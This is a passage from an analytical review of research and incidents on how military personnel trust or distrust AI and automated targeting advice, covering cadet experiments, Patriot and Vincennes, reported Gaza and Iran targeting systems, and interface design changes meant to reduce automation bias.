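Cadets were influenced more by how well tested the adviser was said to be than by whether it was a person or a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. They switched about equally often for an AI (6.5%) and a human analyst (6.1%). The description of testing made little difference to civilians, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials. The ratio between the cadets' rates is more dependable than the rates themselves, because the paper also gives their overall switching rate as 14% without explaining the difference.

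Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated, and there is a good case for that. Outside an experiment, a system that has passed extensive tests is usually better than one that hasn't. The words "under these conditions" also indicate that the tests covered the task at hand, so an officer who ignored such a sentence would be discarding useful evidence.

But in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the cadets' extra switching could not have made them more accurate on average. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim that an adviser has been tested, but not whether they would notice if the claim were false. That matters because anyone who controls the screen can add such a claim, including a supplier whose tests took place in another climate or against older aircraft.

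Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the sentence and the adviser's accuracy independently and giving feedback after each round. If the "well tested" adviser kept making mistakes, well-calibrated cadets would at first follow it more often and then stop, while cadets who were merely swayed by the label would continue to follow it more often.

A little knowledge of AI may not help people judge such claims, though greater knowledge may. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, including the 702 civilians mentioned earlier. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people confident about AI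 before they can recognise its limits.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could move them from mild aversion to overconfidence. The cadets started further along it than the matched civilians, averaging 0.41 on the index of AI background compared with 0.25. Yet in the regression on both groups together, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. That result may be compatible with the curve, because the regression tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

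Real expertise was also rare in the larger survey. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The upper end of the curve therefore mostly describes people who had heard a lot about AI or used it often.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The abstract of the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system's interface and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

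*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system, but that giving them more detailed information removed the difference. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three points of source data with each proposed strike.

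The study deserves to be taken seriously because of its sample and realistic interface. Shereshevsky is also right that legal scholars have often assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence from people who do the work. He concludes the study found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that it is a single study with clear limits.

Officers' willingness to approve strikes can't show automation bias unless some of the recommendations are known to be wrong. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 70 of 100 that software proposes (invented figures). They prefer the human source. But if 40 of the software's targets are wrong, between 10 and 40 of the 70 strikes they approve are mistakes. The officers would then be following wrong machine advice even though they approve fewer of the software's proposals than the analysts'.

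Approving fewer of the software's targets than the analysts' could also be reasonable. If the analysts' targets are right 80% of the time and the software's 70%, the gap in approvals is good calibration. Researchers can call the gap aversion only if they know that the software is at least as accurate as the analysts.

It is also unclear why more detail closed the gap. Officers may have used the source data to tell good targets from bad ones, or the extra detail may have made them more willing to approve the software's targets in general. Explanations often had the second effect in the civilian experiments. Repeating the study with planted errors, such as source data that places the suspect in a different building, would show which happened.

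Officers may also have cared about accountability as well as accuracy. Before the experiments, the team's project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, raised the possibility that decision-makers would prefer human assessments because nobody may be accountable for a machine's error. If that were the main reason, a more accurate system wouldn't change their minds. The effect of the extra detail suggests that accountability was not the only reason.

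An AI system can greatly increase the number of strikes even if officers are reluctant to accept its recommendations. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the targets from the human process and only 60% of those from the AI system, they would still approve 10,950 strikes a year from the AI system, compared with 90 from the human process. Shereshevsky worries that this volume could lead to far more destruction even if every target is lawful. It could also lead to more errors, because an officer with 50 targets a day has less time to examine each one. The experiments measured individual decisions and did not test that workload.

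### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking directly about their trust in AI. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents rate several hypothetical cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature changes the rating. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army had adopted a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians killed.

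Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. This table gives the clearest effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From at most two civilian deaths to the highest number in the study | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
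| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or an ally had also adopted it. Their attitudes were mixed. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

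In this survey, civilian deaths reduced trust almost three times as much as maximum precision raised it, which suggests that "trust" partly meant approval. A system can identify every target correctly and still cause many civilian deaths because of where commanders choose to use it, so an officer may give it a low rating while believing that it works as designed.

The survey is weak evidence of how much officers rely on AI. Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines, but officers who favour human oversight in a questionnaire may still accept a recommendation during a busy shift. In the Canadian combat identification experiments, changes to the device affected people's trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. The survey also told officers how precise each system was and how many people it had killed, information an operator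 doesn't have when a recommendation appears.

The survey described a technology used in war, including for strikes or relaying communications, but Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko suggests that future surveys could describe strategic deliberations explicitly, and acknowledges that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

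### Australian cadets and labels on video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes Australian experiments in which 81 officer cadets watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot. The cadets played a gunner at a remote weapon who was protecting colleagues and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips a person appeared with either a rifle or a camera, and in others with either a gun or a phone. A third of the clips had correct labels in the style of object recognition software, a third had wrong labels and a third had none.

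The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that these cadets could see too well to need the labels, so they showed another 27 cadets darker, blurrier video. The labels still had no significant effect.

| Right decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Degraded video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

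The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If each decision is treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between correct and wrong labels is about 8 percentage points for the clear video and 12 for the degraded one. Labels probably made little difference to cadets who watched the clear video, but the group that watched the degraded video was too small to show whether the same was true for them.

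Half of the labels were wrong, so a label gave almost no information about what the person was holding. Cadets who ignored the labels therefore had about the right level of trust in them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the cadets were told in advance that labels could be wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. That was sensible here, but if they reacted the same way to a system that is right 95% of the time, they would discard a lot of good information.

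Such information could have prevented serious errors. The researchers estimate that cadets who saw clear video made the right decision 94% of the time when a uniformed figure carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he carried an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds of them shot the figure with the camera. Correct labels didn't measurably reduce these shootings.

The paper reports that decisions were right 96.1% of the time when holding fire was correct and 68.9% of the time when shooting was correct, and concludes that cadets hesitated to fire. These figures are inconsistent with the result for the camera. They make sense if they mean that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were. If so, the cadets rarely missed a threat, but almost a third of the people they shot were harmless.

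The cadets were also confident when they were wrong, and even more so with the degraded video. An operator who feels sure has little reason to look at a label. When the researchers asked the cadets how labels had affected them, their answers mostly depended on whether the label agreed with what they already thought. With degraded video, they said that correct labels had helped in 37.7% of cases and that wrong labels had done harm in 45.2%. The effect they reported did not show up clearly in their decisions.

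### An assistant that took attention without giving much help

Operators can also be worse off if they consult a system but don't follow its advice. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built on OpenAI models. The work involved CAE, a simulation company, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants protected a site from intruders, attacks and accidents by sending out a drone, a guard, a patrol boat and other units. The assistant suggested the next step in a text window and answered typed questions.

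The ten participants were company employees with no military experience, so the results are only weak evidence of how trained staff would behave. Each participant did the task with and without the assistant, at a low workload (5 threats) and a high workload (14 threats).

| | Low workload, no assistant | Low workload, assistant | High workload, no assistant | High workload, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
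| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Trust in the assistant (out of 100) | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

Participants asked the assistant roughly one substantive question per session, whatever the workload, but they did not ignore it. They spent about 20% of their time looking at it, which left them less time to watch the map and the event messages. At the high workload, people with the assistant investigated about two fewer threats out of 14.

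Trust fell at the high workload although the software was the same. That could be a reaction to stress, but it could also be sound judgement. The assistant had no information about where the units were, which matters most when several threats require them at once. It also made mistakes that an attentive user could catch. It placed the main entrance on the water side of the site, and when asked for more armed units, it replied that they were available although there was only one.

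Price and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants found the suggestions unhelpful or simply didn't carry them out. The trial is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of a text-heavy display than of whether people trusted the suggestions too much or too little. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but their answers would still take time to read.

### Why the results differ

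The studies asked different questions about different tasks:

| Participants | What they judged | How often the AI was right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets and civilians | Aircraft | Half the time | Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often |
| Israeli personnel | Proposed strikes | No known right answer | They preferred human sources until they saw more detail |
| Senior US officers | Descriptions of AI technologies | Precision stated in advance | Civilian deaths reduced trust the most |
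| Australian cadets | Whether to shoot a person on video | Half the time | Labels had no detectable effect |
| Company employees | Threats to a site | Not measured | The assistant took attention and didn't improve results |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because participants could check the AI's advice for themselves in some studies but not in others. The Australian cadets, who could see the person in the video, and the West Point cadets, who could compare each aircraft with a guide, mostly kept to their own judgement. The civilians in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, who could not look at the images again, usually deferred to the robot. Many of Tossell and colleagues' cadets also deferred on a moral question, which they could not check by looking. Military personnel may therefore be much more resistant to a wrong label on a clear picture than to a wrong summary of reports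 they haven't read.

High stakes may make officers look more averse to AI than they are. Distrust of the software and reluctance to kill civilians would both usually lead an unsure officer to refuse a strike, so an experiment on strike approvals can't easily separate them. Researchers could test this by having the system advise against a strike because civilians are present. An officer who distrusts software would override that warning more often than the same warning from a human analyst, while an officer who is only cautious would accept both.

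The studies also left out the conditions in which automation bias is most likely. Time pressure was low. Some of the Australian cadets found 20 seconds too long for a decision, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Nobody had to supervise a system whose reliability stayed constant while also doing another job. People in the older automation experiments missed the most errors in that situation. People also have good reason to stay alert when advice is wrong half the time.

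Researchers use unreliable advice partly because it produces more errors to study. In the West Point experiment, the AI gave the cadets wrong advice in about 258 of 516 trials. An AI that was right 99% of the time would have done so in about five. To produce 258 errors with that AI, each of the 236 cadets would have to judge about 110 recommendations, which would take just under an hour at 30 seconds each. Each cadet would see only one or two errors, but their combined results would show how often military personnel catch a mistake by a system they have good reason to trust.

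## What part did the interface play in accidents and combat operations?

In combat, users have good reason to trust the system and face real consequences for being slow, conditions that most of those experiments lacked. But the evidence is worse. Unlike experimenters, who know in advance which advice is wrong, investigators work backwards from a disaster, when the correct reading of a screen looks more obvious than it did to the crew. The two older cases have published inquiries, but most public information about Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officials and from denials.

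### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the first with Aegis, a system that combines radar, identification and missile guidance. Aegis recorded its data, so the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare this data with the crew's reports. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet shortly before it was shot down. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming down towards them, and one late report put it at 7,800 feet and descending.

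The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked. It blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data by people who expected an attack. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists their reasons for expecting one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

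Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against the machine, in which a crew trained to put human judgement first failed to take in correct information. That describes the outcome well enough, but it overstates how far the crew overruled good advice. Aegis held an altitude figure and a transponder reply in a mode that airliners use and military aircraft can also use. The crew had to draw its own conclusion from these, with no message reading "civilian aircraft, climbing".

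The other reading starts from how the crew had to get the altitude. The large screens showed each aircraft's position and heading, but altitude appeared as a number on a small readout that didn't show whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, an operator had to remember the number and compare it with another reading some seconds later, in a dark room during a gun battle. With only two readings to compare, misreading or mishearing one could reverse the apparent trend.

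Two more features of the consoles may have misled people. An operator reported a military transponder code, and the inquiry's likely explanation was that he had left his interrogation marker over Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft shared, after the airliner had flown on. Fisher and Kingma, in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001), discuss a confusion over track numbers. The airliner's first number had passed to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number on a console would have seen accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

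The Navy was concerned enough about the display to fund years of research afterwards, in a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One of the program's prototypes showed an aircraft's recent altitude as a line, so operators did not have to remember the previous reading.

The two readings are more compatible than their supporters sometimes allow. The display made the true trend laborious to find, and the crew relied on their expectations instead. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that also tracked the airliner, later wrote that he had judged it no threat. So a crew could get the right answer from the information available that morning, although the Sides was not in the middle of a fight.

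### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In Iraq in 2003, operators of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, went along with the system when it was wrong. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and took part in the Army's later study of what went wrong.

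Patriot has two engagement modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to fire on such missiles in self-defence. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since Hawley reports that the battery in the F-18 incident was in automatic mode.

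Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it would still select targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker, and detected the F-18.

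Human factors researchers call this a mode error, meaning an action that would be right in one mode but has a different effect in another. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" is a preparation, but in automatic mode with a target already selected, it amounts to "fire". The commanders' safeguard was meant to prevent a second accident, but it helped to cause one because it changed the effect of "ready" without changing the word.

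An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and called it hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, faulted the operating philosophy, the protocols, the displays and the software, according to Kahn and colleagues.

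Hawley's history of Patriot is the best evidence in these cases that policy can change reliance while the controls stay much the same. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was delighted with it. Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 paper, without effect. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Over the same period, the Army cut crews' training and experience.

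Kahn and colleagues compare this with the Navy's use of Aegis. Aegis can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing without human input, yet the Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact even when the system could do it alone. Navy manuals also warn that the identification equipment may malfunction. The comparison shows that two services can use similar machines very differently. It doesn't show which approach is safer, because the shootdowns of one airliner and two friendly jets are too few to compare, and the two services faced different threats.

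Correcting over-reliance made it harder to defend against ballistic missiles. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get that permission. Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

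No inquiry has published system recordings for Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), the main account, appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and draws on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Gospel marks buildings and that Lavender marks people by rating how likely each is to be a militant. They also said that Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 people.

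One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The check was mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said that early in the war the army examined a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then allowed use of the list without a full review of each case.

The Israeli military disputes this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true. The twenty-second review might have been the last of several steps, after someone else had spent an hour on the file. But if the officers are right about the sampling, nobody had done that earlier work for many of the names.

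If the reported figures are right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked (10%) were marked wrongly, and checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Such a check would find the women on the list but almost none of the wrongly marked men.

Abraham's sources said much more about orders than about the interface. They described pressure to produce more targets, a changing rating threshold, and permission early in the war to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. These were commanders' decisions, so the reports are weak evidence about interface design even if they are entirely accurate.

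### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven Smart System was central to the planning. Reports differ on how much of the target list came from it. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* says the software helped generate recommendations for hundreds of targets in the first day, while NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran* says it prepared more than a thousand strike options beforehand. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI let officers go through vast amounts of data in seconds, and that people kept the final decision.

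Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, about an hour after the strikes began. The provincial governor gave the time as 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating them was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

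The fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in it. They said the site was entered into Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. According to the officials, work on target lists that used to take staff hours now took minutes, and some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was out of date or inconsistent.

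That last detail is the clearest reported case of scope-level overestimation in combat. Palantir told the paper that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly built a feature that re-examines the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, which is roughly what the staff thought the software already did.

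The officials couldn't explain where the expectation came from. The display is a plausible source. Maven merges more than 150 data inputs into one consistent picture, and someone looking at it may assume that the software reconciled the inputs and would have flagged any conflicts. Nobody has published evidence for this, and a careless briefing or a sales presentation could also have created the expectation.

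An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so Maven could not have shown this crucial evidence. The changes were also visible in overhead commercial images from 2018, which show painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Anyone who opened a recent image and looked at it for a minute would have had a good chance of stopping the strike.

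No one from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, either. The Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have caught the mistake.

According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission also found that the failure to update the targeting data and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects these findings and has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

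| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The building was recognisably a school, walled off from the base | Satellite images, UN mission |
| The missiles hit the building they were aimed at | UN mission |
| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed officials |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| Maven malfunctioned | No published evidence; Palantir denies fault |
| Software chose the target without human approval | No published evidence; the military says people decided |

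There are fewer independent sources for the third and fourth rows than there are articles about them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* both repeat the officials' account and credit it to Bloomberg. The Straits Times also reported in October that the Pentagon planned to hold its own report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although officials described it as nearly complete. The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

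### How a review becomes assent

In the Palantir demonstrations that NDTV describes, an analyst can send a reconnaissance drone for more pictures before the chatbot's courses of action go to a commander for approval, but this step is optional. A commander asked to approve an airstrike would therefore need to see whether the target had been well checked or was the chatbot's first guess.

Approval at a step like this can lose its value without anyone deciding to be careless, most simply when targets arrive faster than reviewers can check them properly. If *r* reviewers receive *a* targets an hour, each target gets at most 60*r*/*a* minutes. Four reviewers with 48 targets an hour have five minutes for each. If software raises the flow to 240 targets an hour, they have one minute for each and can no longer do a check that takes five, even if the procedure requires it.

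On the first day in Iran, a single reviewer working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes. Staff can prepare target lists well before a war, so these figures don't estimate how long reviews actually took. The Minab site had been in the database for years, which left plenty of time to check it before the deadline removed the last chance to do so.

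The default setting determines what happens to targets that nobody has time to examine. Patriot is the clearest example, because if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in one mode and fires in the other. Suppose 100 targets include 5 wrong ones, and officers have time to examine 60 and catch 80% of the errors among them. On average, 3 of the wrong targets are among the 60, and 0.6 of those get through. If unexamined targets go ahead, the other 2 wrong targets also get through, for a total of 2.6. If unexamined targets wait, the total stays at 0.6, but 38 correct targets are delayed. A commander in a hurry will be much more aware of the 38 delayed targets than of the 2 wrong ones.

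Some defaults are harder to notice because they take things off the screen. Aegis has a setting that automatically removes tracks, such as clutter caused by weather, from the display if they meet criteria for being false. This spares the crew useless symbols, but they can't review the removal because there is nothing left to click on.

Batch approval, where one action accepts a whole list, can let a high-risk target through because the average risk is low. Suppose 49 of the 50 targets on a list each have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other has a 50% chance. If striking a wrong target is four times as bad as missing a good one, an officer should reject any target with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, which rules out the last one. But the average for the list is about 3%, so an officer who must accept or reject the whole list will accept it. Even if every target had only a 2% chance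 of being wrong, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in the list.

Time targets penalize officers for checking carefully. Most careful checks find nothing, and on a chart of minutes per target, those checks look the same as delays. Palantir's technology chief has praised Maven for letting the force do more than twice as much in a day of strikes with far fewer analysts. An officer who hears that praise learns that her superiors count output and staffing, and no total includes the strikes she might have prevented.

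None of these four mechanisms requires an operator to overestimate the system. A reviewer could believe that a tenth of the targets were wrong and still approve nearly all of them if she had only a minute for each and no way to tell which were wrong. A 99% approval rate is therefore poor evidence of automation bias by itself.

### Operator bias or command policy?

Some people conclude from these cases that interfaces and human psychology cause the errors, and that the remedy is better displays and better training. Others hold that commanders cause the errors by setting the threshold for a target, the pace of work and the number of people who check.

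The policy view explains more of the Iranian and Gazan cases as reported. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam (2026), for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the administration had let lower-level officers authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of target. Such changes can increase errors even if the display and everyone's trust in the AI stay the same. Suppose that 5% of the targets above a strict cut-off are wrong, that 20% of those above a looser one are wrong, and that reviewers catch half the errors in either case. Loosening the cut-off then raises the number of wrong strikes from 2.5 to 10 per 100 recommendations.

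But policy doesn't explain every mistake. No policy caused the tactical director to forget which mode his batteries were in, or the Vincennes crew to take a climbing aircraft for a descending one. At Minab, the order to hurry doesn't explain why staff thought the software was checking its sources. If they had known it wasn't, some might have checked the date of the intelligence, even in a short review.

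Policy and interface design also affect each other. Patriot crews encountered the Army's preference for automatic fire as the position of a switch. Commanders can set a tempo because an interface makes it possible, and staff may accept it because they think the software is doing the checking. That belief would also make the staffing cuts look safer than they were. I think policy mostly explains how many unchecked targets reach the last step, while the interface matters more for what a reviewer does in the minute that remains.

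Logs could separate them. A system like Maven can record when a reviewer opened a target, which images and reports they looked at, how old those were, how many targets were waiting, what the default was, and what the reviewer decided. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the platform had passed 100,000 users by September, so records should be plentiful. It is harder to know which targets were wrong, because errors in real strikes often come to light only if journalists or investigators visit the site. Planting known errors in exercises avoids this problem.

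Suppose an exercise varied the length of the queue and the design of the screen separately, and reviewers caught these shares of the planted errors (the figures are invented):

| | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| **Current display** | 60% | 20% |
| **Display that shows the age of the intelligence** | 75% | 25% |

Here a shorter queue adds 40 to 50 percentage points and a better display only 5 to 15, so tempo would be the main problem. Tempo would also explain why the better display adds so little, since people with a long queue have no time to use it. A larger effect from the display at both queue lengths would instead support the view that the interface is the main problem.

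Records from real operations can answer narrower questions:

| What the logs show | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Reviewers had time to spare but approved without opening the evidence | Over-reliance on the system |
| They opened the evidence when the queue was short and stopped when it grew | Tempo |
| They opened it, and the image or report was years old with no visible date | Display or data |
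| They raised doubts and a superior approved the strike anyway | Command policy |
| Errors rose after someone lowered the cut-off, with checking unchanged | Command policy |

Even these patterns need careful interpretation, because queues are longest during the heaviest fighting, when targets may also be harder to judge. A fair comparison would look at similar targets that reached reviewers at busy and quiet times. Logs also record clicks but not conversations, so they would not show if a reviewer who approved a target in five seconds had discussed it for an hour the day before.

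Log entries for the Minab strike could show who last opened an image of the site, the image's date, and how long the target stayed on screen before someone approved it. Analysts could also compare how often staff opened the evidence before and after Palantir introduced its new checking feature. If staff now open it less often, the feature has to catch more errors than they used to. Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over its report on the strike, and the House version would set a deadline of 30 days after the report's completion.

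## Which design changes reduce misplaced trust, and what do they cost?

A reviewer with one minute to assess a target can examine the evidence or press "approve" at once. Designers have tried to get people to examine the evidence by making them wait, answer questions, decide before they see the advice, read about the system's faults or practise on examples of its mistakes. Most of these changes have helped in at least one experiment, but most take time, and some also make people reject correct advice.

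### Less trust or better judgement?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One designer adds a banner reading "This system makes mistakes", which makes operators warier of every recommendation. Another makes only the errors easier to spot. The figures below are invented.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good advice discarded | Bad advice followed | Total errors |
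|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 95% | 80% | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| With the banner | 85% | 60% | 135 | 60 | 195 |
| With errors easier to spot | 95% | 60% | 45 | 60 | 105 |

Each change prevents 20 cases of automation bias, but the banner also adds 90 cases of algorithm aversion because it lowers operators' trust without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The two changes would look equally good in a study that measured only how often people followed wrong advice.

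The banner could still be worth having if wrong advice is harmful enough. Suppose a change reduces the share of wrong advice that people follow by *w* and the share of right advice by *r*, and the system's accuracy is *a*. If following bad advice is *c* times as harmful as discarding good advice, the change reduces total harm only when

*c* > *a* × *r* / [(1 − *a*) × *w*].

The banner is worthwhile only if *c* is above 4.5. If the system were 99% accurate and the banner had the same effect on operators, *c* would have to be above 49.5. Making operators warier is therefore much harder to justify with a very accurate system, unless the errors it prevents are catastrophic.

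### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, brought the idea into AI research. In its online experiment, 199 people tried to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

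When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people shown its advice right away followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing step followed the advice 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

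Across all the questions, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. Given that 5-point loss and the 19-point gain when the suggestion was wrong, forcing is worthwhile for a 90% accurate system if *c* is above about 2.4, and for a 99% accurate one if *c* is above about 26. These thresholds are rough, but they are about half the banner's, so forcing did more than make people wary.

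Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though not more mentally demanding. Those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

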